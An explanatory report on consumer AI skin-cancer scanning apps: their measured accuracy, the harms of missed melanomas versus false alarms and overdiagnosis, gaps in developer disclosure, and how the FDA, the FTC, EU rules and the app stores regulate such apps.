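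People seem more willing to follow a high-risk result than a low-risk one. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, showed hypothetical app results to 879 Dutch adults. The odds that participants intended to follow the advice were 2.9 times as high when the result was high risk, and 1.7 times as high when a dermatologist had supervised the AI. The difference between high-risk and low-risk results is mildly good news about false reassurance, since some people will ignore a wrong low-risk result, but it also means that more false alarms will lead to appointments. The participants came from a hospital's patient panel, their average age was 62, and one in five had already had skin cancer, so younger app users might respond differently.

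### The harm from false reassurance

Alam, the Northwestern study's senior author, ranks false reassurance as the biggest risk, while Lamb, the outside dermatologist, told ABC News that the apps "can give you false reassurance or make you overly anxious".

For any one person, Alam is clearly right. No one knows how often, if ever, false reassurance from an app leads to a death. None of the studies described so far followed people whose melanoma an app had missed to see what happened to them, so researchers have to rely on evidence about other kinds of delay.

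*Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Delay of Melanoma Diagnosis* (Pellegrini, Caini and colleagues, 2024) cites a model of melanoma growth by Tejera-Vaquerizo and Nagore in which a three-month delay lowers ten-year survival from 90% to 87.6%. That would be one additional death for about every 42 patients delayed. Someone who trusts a low-risk result from an app could wait much longer than three months.

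Pandemic lockdowns provided a rough test of what happens when people see dermatologists less often. Pellegrini and colleagues pooled 45 studies and found that melanomas diagnosed afterwards were more advanced. The odds that a tumor was more than 2 millimeters thick, rather than less than 1 millimeter, were 62% higher than before. But these odds can rise even if no tumor has grown, because fewer people with thin melanomas come in.

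This seems to have happened in Belgium. The average melanoma there was 2.49 millimeters thick in April 2020, compared with 1.44 in earlier years, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Incidence and Thickness*, but the median hardly changed. Diagnoses in the two thinner categories fell by 60% and 71%, while those in the thickest fell by only 21%. Thickness was close to normal in the other months of 2020 and 2021. Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have concentrated on the most suspicious cases, in which case deaths might rise less than their results suggest.

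Other researchers have studied patients who wait for surgery after a diagnosis:

- *What is Elective Oncologic Surgery in the Time of COVID-19*, a review, covers an analysis of 153,219 melanoma patients. Overall survival was clearly worse only after delays of 90 days or more, although patients with stage I disease did worse with each additional month.
- *Analysis of Time Between Skin Lesion and Lymph Node Biopsies* found no link between waiting time and spread to the lymph nodes in 642 patients, all of whom had surgery within 90 days.
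- *Implications of wait times for sentinel node biopsy on melanoma disease progression* followed 1,625 British patients. The disease progressed before surgery in 1.54% of those who waited more than 90 days for a lymph node biopsy and 0.34% of the others.

These results are reassuring about short waits, but they don't apply well to people who use apps. A doctor had usually removed much or all of the original tumor before these patients' wait began. Someone whose app wrongly rated a cancer low-risk still has the whole tumor and no operation scheduled.

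The closest comparison is with patients whose melanoma was at first mistaken for something else. *Initial misdiagnosis of melanoma located on the foot* reports five-year survival of 63.5% for these patients and 88.4% for those diagnosed correctly at first. The median delay was nine months. Delay may not explain the whole 25-point gap, since a melanoma that doesn't look like one may also be a more aggressive type or thicker to begin with.

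An app's effect on delay also depends on how long people would have waited without it, which is often a long time. In *Malignant melanoma*, an audit at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, half of the patients waited at least 180 days to seek help after noticing a new or changing lesion. Xavier, Drummond-Lage and colleagues (2016) interviewed 211 patients for *Delay in cutaneous melanoma diagnosis* and found that most had thought the spot wasn't important. An app could have saved some of them months by flagging the spot, but a wrong all-clear would have confirmed their belief that it was unimportant.

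The Dutch studies show no sign of widespread harm in the first year. If low-risk verdicts had kept many people with cancer from seeing a doctor, users who received only those verdicts might have had fewer cancer claims than non-users, and they didn't. But neither study could have detected a few missed melanomas, and the harm from a missed melanoma can take years to appear. SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* calls a sensitivity of 83% in a large independent study "a solid result", though an app with that sensitivity would still miss about one concerning lesion in six.

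### The harm from false alarms

The harm from false alarms is better documented. For every 1,000 people offered the app in SPOT, about 13 more had a claim for a benign lesion. The harm to most of them was probably small, but their appointments take up time that a dermatologist could have spent on someone with cancer.

A less obvious harm is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble. In accuracy studies, this counts as a success for the app, but the patient gets surgery, years of checkups and a cancer diagnosis for no benefit. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with melanoma in situ may be as anxious and as afraid of recurrence as people with invasive melanoma.

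Greco and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that 67% to 76% of in situ melanomas are overdiagnosed, and an American estimate that exceeds 80% in some groups. These estimates are uncertain because researchers infer them from population trends and cannot tell which patients' melanomas would have stayed harmless. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger. In Denmark, diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, while melanoma deaths stayed about the same. A large American screening program found more thin melanomas without reducing the number of thick ones.

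If SkinVision did raise skin cancer diagnoses in SPOT, some of the additional cancers may not have needed to be found. Many would have been basal cell carcinomas, which rarely kill. The number of diagnoses can't show whether the app did more good than harm, and the number of thick melanomas or deaths would be a better measure. With about 50 melanomas among 19,000 people in a year, a trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in either.

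Alam's ranking is right for someone deciding whether to trust a low-risk result. But false alarms and overdiagnosis affect many more people than missed melanomas do, so they matter more than the headlines suggest for an insurer deciding whether to offer an app to everyone.

### Doctors' advice and the problem of access

Lamb warns against using an app to sort spots and tells patients to get in touch about anything that "bleeds, burns, or itches". Lamb recommends seeing a primary care doctor for a referral to a dermatologist, who can examine the spot in person. Lamb and the Northwestern researchers also recommend checking for the ABCDE signs. So a low-risk result from an app is never a reason to cancel an appointment or ignore a changing spot.

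This advice is easy to follow for people who can see a dermatologist within a few weeks. Many can't, and the strongest argument for apps is that they could help these people. Wakkee points out that many countries consider it infeasible for doctors to examine everyone's skin routinely. An app costs little, works anywhere with a phone signal and might get someone to act on a spot they would have ignored for another six months. SkinVision makes improved access a main selling point and is planning a US trial with the Mayo Clinic.

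The Dutch trial doesn't refute this argument. Its participants had insurance and a GP, so the app could help them less than it would help people in a place with few doctors. But no comparable trial has tested an app in such a place, and there are reasons to doubt that the benefit would be large. An alarm is useful only if the person can then get a biopsy. False alarms do more harm where appointments are scarce, since each one delays somebody else. And the version of SkinVision in the CZ study depended on dermatologists to correct a third of its alarms, which would be hard to arrange where there are few dermatologists.

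Apps also don't reach some of the people who most need help. SPOT excluded anyone without a suitable smartphone, and the CZ users were 48 on average, although skin cancer is most common in older people.

Remote dermatology is a more proven way to reach people, because a specialist still makes the judgment. The review *Early cancer diagnosis and community pharmacies* covers services that photograph pharmacy customers' lesions for remote assessment. In the two largest services, 88.7% of 9,980 lesions and 92.1% of 25,836 lesions needed no follow-up. SkinVision's AI rated 23.5% of the CZ users' pictures as high risk, though the lesions may have differed. The pharmacy figures don't show how many of the dismissed lesions were cancers, so these services could also falsely reassure people.

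Patients seem to value the specialist as well. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* describes a Dutch survey of 1,953 people. The median participant would pay €5 for an assessment by AI alone, €20 if a dermatologist was also involved remotely and €50 to see a dermatologist in person.

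## What app makers disclose about their products

SkinVision has far more published research than most skin-scanner apps. For the others, buyers often have little information beyond the app-store page and the company's website. Several research teams have surveyed what developers disclose there. These surveys show which apps are on sale and what buyers are told, but they don't measure how accurate the apps are.

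### The 2026 European review

A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) conducted the most recent large survey. Sangers, who also led one of the SkinVision studies described earlier, published it with colleagues in the International Journal of Dermatology in July 2026. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026), the team searched Apple's and Google's app stores across 44 European countries and ended up with 420 dermatology apps, only 12% of which reported using AI.

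That search took place in January 2024. In May 2026 the team searched again for AI apps that detect skin cancer, which brought the number of such apps to 38, and compared them with the task force's own recommendations. The *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force* asks developers to be open about data quality, accuracy, intended use, privacy and costs, and to serve diverse groups of patients equally well.

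The numbers of apps below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| What the developer made public | Share of the 38 apps | Number of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Download cost | 92% | 35 |
| Information about privacy | 87% | 33 |
| Input from several professions during development | 42% | 16 |
| User consent for commercial use of data | 37% | 14 |
| Extent of clinical validation | 32% | 12 |
| Diverse skin tones in the training data | 21% | 8 |
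| Comparable performance across patient groups and devices | 13% | 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 8% | 3 |

The two highest figures are partly due to app stores, which display prices and ask developers for privacy details. Developers disclosed much less about whether their apps work. About two-thirds did not disclose how far they had tested their app clinically, and developers described how they would check performance after release for only three of the 38 apps. Checks after release matter because an update can change an app's accuracy without users noticing.

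Dermatology Times reports that only one of the 17 apps the team added in 2026 had a link to peer-reviewed evidence. Some of the others may have been too new to have such evidence, since a clinical study can easily take more than two years from planning to publication, but people could already use them.

In the review, 2% of the 420 apps reported a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European rules. This figure doesn't show how many skin-scanner apps lack a mark they should have, because the 420 include study aids, disease guides and calculators, many of which may not need a CE mark for medical devices.

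The reviewers asked developers for more documents, but most didn't reply. The percentages therefore describe what a careful customer could find in public, and some developers may have done more than they disclosed.

### Earlier surveys

Wongvibulsin and colleagues had found similar gaps in a 2024 JAMA Dermatology review. According to Practical Dermatology's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024), they searched the Apple and Android stores in late 2023 and examined 41 AI apps, about a third of them for detecting skin cancer. Five had supporting peer-reviewed publications, only one of which was a prospective clinical trial at several centers.

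Ten of the 41 apps claimed to make a diagnosis, and none of the ten had a scientific publication to support the claim. The Medical Republic's *Derm and skin cancer apps not trustworthy…yet* reports that two of the ten also lacked a warning that results could be inaccurate and weren't a formal diagnosis, which implies that the other eight carried this warning while claiming to diagnose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved none of the 41, and only two disclosed that they lacked regulatory approval, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

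Users often couldn't find out what would happen to their photographs. The developers of 12 apps said they didn't store them, the developers of 16 said they did, and the other 13 apps had no clear answer. The developers of 19 apps didn't explain how they used the photographs. The developers of 12 used them for research and development, and a large collection of skin photographs can be valuable to a company that trains classifiers.

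Australian researchers have tried to define what a developer should disclose. Ingvar, Oloruntoba and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum labelling requirements for dermatology artificial intelligence-based Software as Medical Device (SaMD)*, asked a panel of experts to vote on ten items for an app's label. More than 75% of the panel had to support an item for it to pass, and all ten did:

- what the app is for
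- who should use it
- the training and test data
- the design of the algorithm
- how it processes images
- clinical validation
- measures of performance
- limitations
- updates
- adverse events

*Examining labelling guidelines for AI-based software as a medical device* (Oloruntoba, Ingvar and colleagues, 2024) applied common labeling recommendations to 21 AI dermatology apps in Australia and found that none fully complied. This is a strict test, because an app that omits one item fails just as one that discloses nothing does.

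A later Australian survey, *Characterising the consumer smartphone app landscape for skin cancer prevention* (Hussain, King and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It examined 34 consumer apps, half of which used AI. Peer-reviewed studies had evaluated 26% of them, up from 8% in a 2019 survey, and 59% reported input from clinicians or other professionals. But only 14 of the 66 apps from the 2019 survey were still available, so the improvement could come largely from weaker apps leaving the market rather than from the remaining developers becoming more open.

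### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of dermatology apps range from dozens to hundreds, partly because some surveys include more kinds of apps. *Usefulness of Smartphones in Dermatology* (Ouellette and Rao, 2022) searched the app stores from the US for dermatology apps of any kind. *Mobile Applications in Dermatology From 2013 to 2025* (Kamel, Ziogaite and colleagues, 2025, preprint) also included cosmetic apps.

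| Survey | When the team searched | What it counted | Apps | Apps with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouellette and Rao | 2022 or earlier | dermatology apps available in the US | 632 | – |
| Wongvibulsin and colleagues | November to December 2023 | English-language dermatology apps with AI | 41 | 41 |
| EADV review | January 2024 | dermatology apps in 44 European countries | 420 | about 50 |
| Kamel and colleagues | January to May 2025 | skin, hair and beauty apps | 474 | 176 |
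| Hussain and colleagues | April to July 2025 | consumer apps for skin cancer prevention or mole checks in Australia | 34 | 17 |
| EADV update | May 2026 | AI apps for detecting skin cancer in Europe | 38 | 38 |

The preprint's count of 176 AI apps is easy to misread because Kamel and colleagues searched for "glowy skin" and "poreless" as well as "melanoma". The most-reviewed app they found was a photo editor with more than 12 million reviews. The AI features were most often for image analysis and beauty scoring. Only 51 of the 474 apps were tools for self-diagnosis or for tracking one's own skin, and not all of those used AI.

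The preprint reports that the market more than doubled, from 229 apps in 2013 to 474 in 2025. The number of self-diagnosis and tracking apps rose much less, from about 41 to 51. But if the counts were comparable, the market would have shrunk by a quarter since Ouellette and Rao's survey, which is hard to believe. Differences in search terms and exclusions probably explain more of the variation between counts than growth does.

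Wongvibulsin's team started with 909 search results, which fell to 391 after the researchers removed duplicates and to 41 after they excluded apps that didn't meet their criteria. News reports can add to the confusion by citing the first number, as The Medical Republic does when it writes that the team found "almost a thousand" apps promising help with skin and hair problems.

The apps on sale also change quickly. Six of the 16 apps that qualified for the Northwestern study disappeared before testing, and Hussain and colleagues lost three between April and July 2025. Yet the European total of 38 doesn't seem to subtract any apps that have disappeared. It equals the 17 new apps plus the about 21 AI apps for diagnosing skin cancer that the 2024 search found. Either all the older apps survived for more than two years, or the total includes some that are no longer on sale.

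### Names and small print

A developer's promises can differ from its disclaimers, as in the Apple App Store listings for Acina's *AI Dermatologist*, MyApps' *Mole Checker*, Smirnov's *Skin Scanner AI* and SkinVision.

| Full name in the store | Promise | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dermatologist: Skin Scanner | "Skin diseases checker" | "not a diagnostic tool" |
| Mole Checker - Skin Scanner | "Early Detection Of Cancer" | "not a diagnostic tool" |
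| Skin Scanner AI: Mole Check | "Fast check without doctor visit" | "does not replace a doctor" |
| SkinVision - Find Skin Cancer | "Reliable skin cancer detector" | "does not give a diagnosis" |

These aren't necessarily apps from the Northwestern study, since many apps have similar names. MyApps even sells an in-app purchase called "AI Dermatologist".

Some of these promises seem inconsistent with the rest of the listing. MyApps advertises early cancer detection in its subtitle, but the description offers only "visual insights" about acne, moles, wrinkles and similar features. Smirnov offers to answer "Is this mole safe?" in seconds without a doctor's visit, but tells users to seek a doctor's advice before making any medical decision.

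The same disclaimer can be reasonable on a different kind of product. The developer of *DermAI* writes that it "is not a medical device" and says it highlights features such as redness, dryness and blemishes.

Acina's app averages 4.5 stars from about 4,900 ratings. The ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone whose melanoma was missed may not know to complain for months. Acina says it trained the AI on "large collections" of skin images but gives no sensitivity or specificity in the listing. The listing also names one company as developer, another as seller and a third as copyright holder, so a buyer can't easily tell who is responsible for the results.

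The app is free to download, but a single result costs $3.99 and a year's access costs $99.99. In the European review, 94% of the 420 apps were free to download, but such apps may still charge fees like these.

MyApps promises "no tracking" in its description, but says in the privacy section of the same page that it may use identifiers and usage data to track people across other companies' apps and websites.

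SkinVision discloses much more. Its *Instructions for Use* (2026) gives a sensitivity above 90% for the three most common skin cancers and a specificity of 89% among its own users. Both figures are higher than the 86.9% and 70.4% that Sangers and colleagues found in clinic patients, perhaps partly because those patients' lesions were harder to judge. But the company doesn't state how many lesions its figures are based on or how it confirmed that users' spots were benign, so readers can't check this explanation.

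The company also says the app helps identify more skin cancers than standard care does. SPOT, the randomized trial, neither established nor ruled out such an increase.

SkinVision gives more useful warnings in its instructions. It advises against using the app on skin types IV to VI, the darker half of the scale dermatologists use, and on spots near scars, in skin folds or under a nail. It also warns that photographs of the same spot taken moments apart can produce different ratings, in which case the user should see a health professional. The app's store description contains neither warning. Someone with dark skin could therefore pay €6.99 for an assessment without reading that the app isn't suitable for them.

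Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status* requires developers of health and medical apps available in Europe, the UK or the US to state whether the app is a regulated medical device. If it is, the store page must show the app's intended use, safety information and a link to the instructions. The rule also covers apps in other categories if their developers have reported frequent medical content, such as Mole Checker, which MyApps lists under "Lifestyle". But developers make the declaration themselves, and those who answer "no" don't have to provide any of this information.

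### What the surveys can't show

A buyer who can't find any validation results for an app has no good basis for trusting its "low risk" rating. The lack of results doesn't prove the app is inaccurate, because the developer may have tested it well and kept the results private, or published them somewhere the reviewers didn't look.

Disclosing more about an app doesn't prove that it is accurate. SkinVision tells users more than the other three developers do, yet hospital studies have measured its sensitivity at anywhere from 41% to 87%.

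The surveys also count apps rather than users, so an app with a few downloads has the same weight as SkinVision, which reports more than six million checks. The typical user could be better or worse informed than the percentages suggest, depending on whether the most popular apps disclose more or less than the rest.

Researchers would need data on both disclosure and accuracy for the same apps to find out whether more open app makers have more accurate products. Only the Northwestern team could make that comparison for the ten apps in its study, because the study doesn't name them.

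Only testing the apps can show how many cancers they miss. Kamel and colleagues report that the apps in the 2022 Memorial Sloan Kettering test had an overall sensitivity of 28%, missing about seven in ten melanomas, and a specificity of 81%.

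## What regulators require and what the study's authors propose

In the US, an app that tells the public whether a mole looks cancerous needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As of March 25, 2026, the agency had not authorized any such app, so it is very unlikely that any of the ten apps in the Northwestern study had authorization. Murad Alam, the study's senior author, wants regulators and developers to tell the public more and apps to meet a minimum standard. US law already requires part of this, but apps reach the app stores without complying.

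### When the FDA treats an app as a medical device

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with a few exceptions. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that the agency judges intent from labels, advertising and other statements by the company. In its example, an app that switches on a light isn't a device if the developer sells it for general lighting, but is one if the developer promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

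The FDA's policy clearly covers skin-scanner apps. Its list of the software the agency most wants to oversee includes software that analyzes an image of a skin lesion and gives the user "an assessment of the risk of the lesion". If an app promises early cancer detection, writing "not a diagnostic tool" beneath the promise doesn't settle whether the policy applies, because the promise is also evidence of what the app is for.

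Practical Dermatology's *The ABCDEs of AI for Skin Cancer Detection* tells doctors that developers of AI health apps don't have to seek FDA clearance. This contradicts FDA policy on apps that rate moles. The article also predicted that most developers would try to avoid regulation with disclaimers, and the app-store listings described earlier fit that prediction.

The first of two exceptions that might look like loopholes is for products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app that reminds people to stay out of strong sun qualifies, even if its developer says this may reduce the risk of skin cancer, but a product meant to screen for a disease does not. The policy allows some notices suggesting that users see a professional, but only in wellness products and only if the notices don't call the result abnormal. A screening app therefore wouldn't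 qualify just by dropping the word "cancer" and suggesting that a professional look at the spot.

The second exception covers some software that supports health professionals' decisions. A mole checker for the public doesn't qualify, both because its users aren't professionals and because it analyzes a medical image. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) counts any picture analyzed for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason. It also gives software that labels a lesion malignant or benign as an example of a device. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental shift.

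All three documents are guidance, so they explain how the FDA reads the law but don't bind anyone. A developer could dispute the agency's reading but would find it hard to argue that a cancer-risk rating has nothing to do with diagnosis.

The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software. According to the FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online questionnaire for developers, this probably includes apps that photograph a lesion so a patient can show it to a doctor. The 2022 policy also includes symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A developer could therefore probably sell a questionnaire based on the ABCDE signs without FDA review, but not an AI that looks for the same signs in a photograph.

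### Devices for doctors

The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), an order about devices for doctors, states that no consumer app had authorization. The statement covers phone and web apps that give laypeople diagnostic or supporting information about skin lesions.

A new type of device normally starts in class III, the highest-risk class, and needs full premarket approval. The FDA can instead put it in a lower class, which lets later developers use a shorter route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. By March 2026, the FDA had not opened that route for consumer mole checkers.

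The FDA has authorized several devices for doctors. In 2011 it approved MelaFind, which photographs lesions in several wavelengths of light, and in 2017 it approved Nevisense, which measures electrical resistance in the skin. The March 2026 order moved both types of device from class III to class II. Both are for physicians trained in skin cancer to use on lesions they already find suspicious. The handheld DermaSensor belongs to a separate class II type that other physicians can also use.

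To sell a device under the March order, a manufacturer has to provide:

- a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions that are likely to spread, or a clinical reason for accepting less
- a clinical justification for the specificity, with no fixed minimum
- evidence that doctors judge lesions more accurately with the device than without it
- test results across ages, parts of the body and skin types
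- evidence that the device gives consistent results with different operators and in difficult conditions
- a label that gives the accuracy figures with their confidence intervals, describes the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and names groups for whom it may not work

The FDA's 90% figure is the same as Northwestern's sensitivity target, but the Northwestern team applied it to all concerning lesions, including precancers, while the FDA applies it to the most dangerous ones. The FDA has no equivalent of the 80% specificity target and authorized DermaSensor with a specificity of about 21%.

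One commenter wanted a stricter rule requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%, but the FDA didn't adopt it. Under that rule, a tool that caught 20 of 20 melanomas would have failed, as would DERM+, the London company's tool, which caught 118 of 126.

At a July 2022 meeting, most of the FDA's outside advisers thought there was too little information about real-world use to set conditions for class II. The FDA disagreed, partly because these devices only assist a trained doctor, but it added a requirement for follow-up studies after sale unless it decides they aren't needed. The advisers also said that a device used alone should meet higher accuracy standards than one that assists a doctor. By that reasoning, a home app would need at least 90% sensitivity for melanoma and much better specificity than DermaSensor's.

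### The Federal Trade Commission's melanoma cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about an app even if the developer never submitted the app to the FDA. In February 2015 the FTC announced cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that had users photograph a mole. MelApp then rated the mole's melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that MelApp's maker, Health Discovery Corporation, had falsely claimed scientific proof of the app's accuracy.

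Health Discovery Corporation and some of Mole Detective's marketers settled. In April 2015, the commission approved the final MelApp order, which required Health Discovery to pay $17,963 (Thibault, 2015, *FTC MelApp Can't Make Melanoma Claims*). The last Mole Detective defendant, Avrom Lasarow, settled that August (Wolff, 2015, *FTC Resolves Case Against “Melanoma Detective” App Marketer*). He is probably the same Lasarow who defended a mole app after Wolf and colleagues' 2013 study.

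The settlements bar the marketers from claiming that a device detects melanoma unless the claim is truthful and rests on human clinical evidence, according to Ad Law Access' *FTC Settles with Health App Marketers for Unsubstantiated Melanoma Detection Claims* (2015). The marketers could in principle keep selling an app that makes no such claim.

These cases probably didn't deter many other developers. The two apps had been on sale for at least three years when the commission acted, MedCity News reports, and a $17,963 payment is small for a company. Mole Detective had sold for up to $4.99, according to the FTC. Eleven years later, developers still promise early cancer detection in app listings. Whether a promise is deceptive depends on the developer's evidence, which buyers usually can't see.

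### CE marking in the EU and the UK

A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU rules. Makers of most devices in class I, the lowest risk class, certify their own products. For higher classes, an independent organization called a notified body must review the evidence first.

When Freeman and colleagues published their BMJ review in 2020, skin-scanner apps were in class I, along with bandages and reading glasses, according to Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis*. A CE mark therefore didn't mean that anyone outside the company had checked an app's accuracy. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the process for awarding the mark didn't adequately protect the public. Jon Deeks, one of the team's leaders, told Physics World that people "rely on the CE mark as a sign of quality".

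The EU has since fixed much of this. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm and to III if it could cause death. A missed melanoma can kill, so there is a case for class III, although a developer could reply that its app only prompts people to see a doctor. All three classes require a notified body to be involved.

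Older apps are an exception. A developer that certified its own app before May 26, 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if it applied to a notified body by a 2024 deadline and hasn't significantly changed the app's design or purpose. So an app's CE mark in 2026 could still be based only on the developer's own certification. A notified body's approval doesn't guarantee a particular sensitivity either, because the regulation doesn't set one.

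The EU's AI Act will add requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight for medical AI that needs a notified body's review. As adopted in 2024, the act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed applying them to medical devices mainly through later, device-specific rules. None of these plans would have applied the requirements to skin-scanner apps by the time the Northwestern study came out.

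After Brexit, Great Britain kept rules based on the older EU directives, which let developers put much diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves. The weakness the BMJ reviewers criticized therefore lasted longer there than in the EU. In 2022 the UK government announced plans to move such software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

### What Apple and Google demand

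As described earlier, Apple requires developers to declare whether a health app is a regulated medical device, but it relies on them to answer honestly. Its App Review Guidelines also require developers to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements, and Apple says it will reject an app if it can't validate them. Under the same guidelines, medical apps should remind users to check with a doctor. Google has developers declare their apps' health features and bans health functions that are misleading or potentially harmful.

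Neither company sets a minimum sensitivity for mole checkers. Apple may also have nothing to validate if an app makes no numerical claim, which gives developers a reason to stay vague.

The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* doesn't treat a store as a device manufacturer just for distributing apps. Regulators therefore have to pursue developers one at a time, and an app can disappear from the stores within months. It would probably be more effective for Apple and Google to ask for an FDA authorization number before listing any app in the US that rates moles. The stores wouldn't need to do any new accuracy testing.

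### Unlawful apps and apps the law doesn't reach

Products that look alike in an app store can differ greatly in legal status. The table gives the likely US status of each kind, based on the FDA documents above.

| What the product does | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Rates a photographed mole as high or low risk | A device that needs authorization, which no consumer app had by March 2026 |
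| Sends a photograph of a mole to a doctor | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules |
| Lists possible conditions from a checklist of symptoms | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules |
| Reminds people to avoid strong sun | Not a device |
| Points out dryness and blemishes for cosmetic purposes | Probably not a device |
| Answers any question, including about a mole | Depends largely on how the company promotes it |

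Selling an app in the first row without authorization is illegal, however accurate the app is. The ten Northwestern apps probably belong in that row because each gave verdicts on lesions, but nobody outside the team can check the apps' wording without knowing their names. Regulators can deal with these apps by enforcing existing law, and a new law would add little.

General chatbots are the hardest to regulate. They can assess a photograph of a mole, and some have missed about half of the malignant lesions in a test. But the FDA focuses on a product's intended use, so it is difficult to treat a chatbot sold as an all-purpose assistant as a skin-cancer device. The law may need to change to cover such a chatbot, unless the company starts promoting it for medical checks.

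An inaccurate app can still be lawful in the EU if its developer is using the transition period or a notified body has accepted its evidence, even though the same app could be illegal in the United States.

### Should regulators publish which apps work?

Alam wants regulators to tell the public which apps work. This would solve a problem for buyers, but the researchers withheld that information themselves.

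The FDA has public databases of the devices it has authorized, but a worried person is unlikely to search them. Its statement that it had authorized no consumer mole checker appears in a long legal order about devices for doctors. As a first step, the agency could put that statement on a page for patients and ask the app stores to link to it, at almost no cost.

Ranking the apps on sale would be harder. A regulator would need a shared set of photographs with biopsy results, kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and would have to repeat the test after major updates. Such a test is feasible, since the Northwestern team ran one with photographs from 193 patients. But an app that did well on clinic photographs could still do badly at home, and people might read a place on the list as an official recommendation. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing both error rates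 for each app instead of a pass or fail.

### Should developers disclose their training data?

Alam also wants developers to describe their training data in a standard format. The FDA already requires this on the labels of devices covered by the March order. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also include it in their joint principles for medical AI, which Practical Dermatology reprints. Under those principles, users should also learn about updates.

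A label describing the training data should cost a small developer little, because the developer already has the data. The label can give the number of pictures, the diagnoses and the range of skin tones without releasing any pictures, which should address any objection that it reveals trade secrets.

Information about an app's training data is of limited benefit to users, however. Someone who reads that an app learned from 50,000 pictures still doesn't know how many melanomas it misses. Such information is most useful when it reveals a gap. For example, nobody should use an app trained only on moles to check a scaly pink patch. Sensitivity and specificity from an independent test would be much more useful to most buyers, so a standard label should put those first.

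### Would disclaimers and referrals help?

The third request is for apps to carry disclaimers and refer users to dermatologists. This is the weakest proposal because many apps already carry disclaimers, and none of the studies described so far tested whether a disclaimer changes what people do after a low-risk result.

A general warning such as "always see a doctor" also doesn't help someone who opened the app to find out whether to see one. A specific warning would probably work better, for instance that the app missed 12 of 100 cancers in testing, or that it isn't suitable for dark skin. It should appear next to the result, since few people will go back to the store page to look for it.

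Referrals have a similar problem. Referring only users with high-risk results does nothing for people whose cancer the app missed, while referring everyone makes the scan pointless and sends dermatologists more patients with harmless spots. A sensible compromise is to refer people with high-risk results and tell everyone else to see a doctor if the spot is new, changing or bleeding. That advice would help some people whose cancer the app missed, but not those who hadn't noticed any of these signs.

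### Do developers need a minimum standard to improve?

Alam argues that without a minimum standard, developers have little reason to improve their apps. This is plausible because customers can see an app's price, speed and star rating but not its sensitivity. The incentives could even favor a less sensitive app, because users learn of a false alarm within weeks, when a doctor tells them the mole is harmless, but may not learn of a missed melanoma for months or years. A developer that wants good reviews might therefore be tempted to set the cut-off for flagging a mole too high.

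SkinVision is the main counterexample. It has paid for clinical studies and a randomized trial, and its revised algorithm caught more melanomas than the original on the same pictures. But SkinVision also sells to insurers, who can ask for evidence before they pay. A company that sells $3.99 results directly to worried individuals has no such buyer. So Alam is probably right about much of the market, though companies that sell to insurers have some reason to produce evidence.

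The US already requires an app to be authorized before sale, but developers can ignore this requirement and still reach customers. This particularly hurts conscientious developers, who would spend years on trials while competitors sell untested apps. A new accuracy standard would leave them in the same position unless it were enforced.

Requiring 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on biopsied lesions would exclude several well-tested clinical tools, so it might keep every app off the market for reasons that have little to do with home use. A better standard would require high sensitivity for melanoma on biopsied lesions and measure specificity on the ordinary spots that people scan at home.

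### Cost, updates and access

The strongest objection to a real standard is the cost of meeting it. In SPOT, the Dutch randomized trial, about 0.3% of participants were diagnosed with melanoma within a year. Establishing 90% sensitivity would take 36 melanomas even if the app missed none, so a developer would have to follow roughly 13,000 similar people for a year. Few small companies could afford that. Regulators could accept a cheaper study of clinic patients before sale and require monitoring of home users afterwards, much as the FDA does for the doctors' devices. The first developer would still pay the most, since later ones could use the shorter route.

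A company that can't afford any of this could still sell an app that stores photographs of moles and sends them to a doctor.

The need to update software quickly is a weaker objection. The FDA doesn't require a new review for minor changes. It expects one for changes that could significantly affect accuracy, such as, in its examples for skin devices, new training data or a different cut-off. But a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make them without a new application each time. For a mole checker, the plan could require each new version to pass the same accuracy test before release. Some delay is reasonable, given how much a new cut-off can change the number of missed cancers.

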